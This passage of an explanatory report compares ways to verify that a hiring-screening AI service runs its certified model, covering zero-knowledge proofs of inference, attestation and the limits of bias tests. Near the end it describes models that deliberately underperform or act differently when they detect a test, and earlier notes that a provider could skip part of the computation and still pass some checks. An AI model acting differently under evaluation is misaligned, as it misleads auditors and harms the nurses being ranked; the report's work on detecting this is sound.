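Proofs of inference have become much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an early system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion weights. The later *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, targeted GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Two more systems followed in November 2026: FlashProve, which Anthropic introduced in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), and a system from the company MoonMath.ai, which Solberg (2026) describes in *Sable*.

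| System | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues (2024) | 250,000 weights | 2,781 seconds per answer |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | About 22 seconds |
| zkLLM, measured in 2026 | 7 billion weights | 388 seconds |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion weights, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |

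The hardware and tasks differed, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, Sable took about 0.02 seconds per token on a model around 130,000 times as large as the one that took 46 minutes in 2024.

At these speeds, proving a bias test is affordable. Sable cost 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. If each application took that many, a test with 20,000 applications would cost about $1,300 and occupy one graphics chip for three weeks, or 21 chips for a day. But Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that secret weights would leak after about 20,000 of them. Pellworth would therefore have to use FlashProve, which hides the weights, or trust Orlund with the proofs.

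Proving every ranking the hospital receives would take more computation. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it, and *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. The hospital could instead ask for proofs of a few randomly chosen rankings each month. Pellworth would have to save the inputs and wouldn't know in advance which rankings it would have to prove.

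### Proofs about a copy

These proofs need exact arithmetic, but AI chips round fractions in ways that vary slightly from one run to the next. FlashProve and Sable therefore generate proofs for a version of the model converted to whole numbers. Sable's version chose a different most likely token from the original at 13.7% of positions, while FlashProve's did so at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. On two standard sets of test questions, Sable's versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals.

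A proof about the whole-number version doesn't cover the original, so Pellworth would have to use the converted version for its customers and Orlund would have to audit that one. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) regards this mismatch as a basic flaw, because an honest provider that runs the original may be unable to produce a proof. Song's system leaves the service as it is and proves that randomly chosen pieces of the real calculation were correct to within normal rounding. With the default settings, though, a provider could skip just under half of the work on every answer and still pass. Song accepts this because common ways of cheating, such as using a smaller model, make nearly all of the work wrong. Cutting the share that can be skipped from a half to a tenth takes about 6.6 times as many samples.

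FlashProve has gaps too. According to Solberg, its default proof covers only one token of a reply and doesn't check whether the provider cut the reply short. This would leave room for cheating with a chatbot, but it could be enough for Screener, which might give its score as a single token.

| Method | What it shows | Cost | Whom one must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | A file is the one Orlund examined | Almost nothing | Pellworth, to run that file |
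| Comparing answers | The service's answers differ from the certified model's, or the test found no difference | Under $1 per test in 2024, more to catch partial substitution | Whoever supplies the reference answers |
| Fingerprints of the calculation | The service used the expected model, prompt and precision | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, plus a rerun | A checker who holds the weights |
| Remote attestation | Which software and weights a sealed computer loaded | About 3% to 16% slower on a graphics chip, 48 times dearer in the 2025 prototype | The chip's maker and whoever can open the computer |
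| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights gave this answer | Roughly 70 to 95 times the ordinary calculation | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof |

### A perfect proof of a poor test

All these methods could work flawlessly while Screener goes on treating nurses unfairly. South and colleagues write that a proven evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Suppose Screener puts forward 40% of locally trained nurses and 36% of equally qualified nurses who trained abroad. Orlund's test has 10,000 applications, but only 50 come from nurses who trained abroad. The standard error for a group of 50 is

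√(0.36 × 0.64 / 50) ≈ 6.8 percentage points,

so chance could easily hide a gap of four points or produce one. Orlund would need about 1,100 such applications to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A zero-knowledge proof of the smaller test would be valid, and because it can keep individual answers private, readers might see only an overall score.

Pellworth could also choose a test that Screener already passes, or train Screener on the test. Orlund can prevent that training by making Pellworth commit to Screener's weights before Orlund picks the test. It's harder to stop Pellworth from choosing the test if Pellworth is paying Orlund and can find another certifier.

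The model may also behave differently when tested. Schnabl and colleagues cite research on models that deliberately do badly in evaluations, and a model could equally do better than usual. Test applications often look artificial, with tidy layouts and invented hospitals, and a model could learn to treat them differently without anyone at Pellworth intending it. Remote attestation wouldn't detect this, because it would correctly show that the same weights handled the test and the hospital's applications. Reading the software wouldn't help either, because the difference would be somewhere in billions of numbers that nobody knows how to read reliably. A 2026 position paper states the general objection in its title, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*.

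Orlund could narrow the gap by testing with real applications. With the hospital's permission, it could take a random sample of applications that Screener had already ranked, change only the country where each nurse trained, and submit the altered copies among the next month's ordinary applications. If the copies scored differently from the originals, Orlund would have evidence of bias in normal use.
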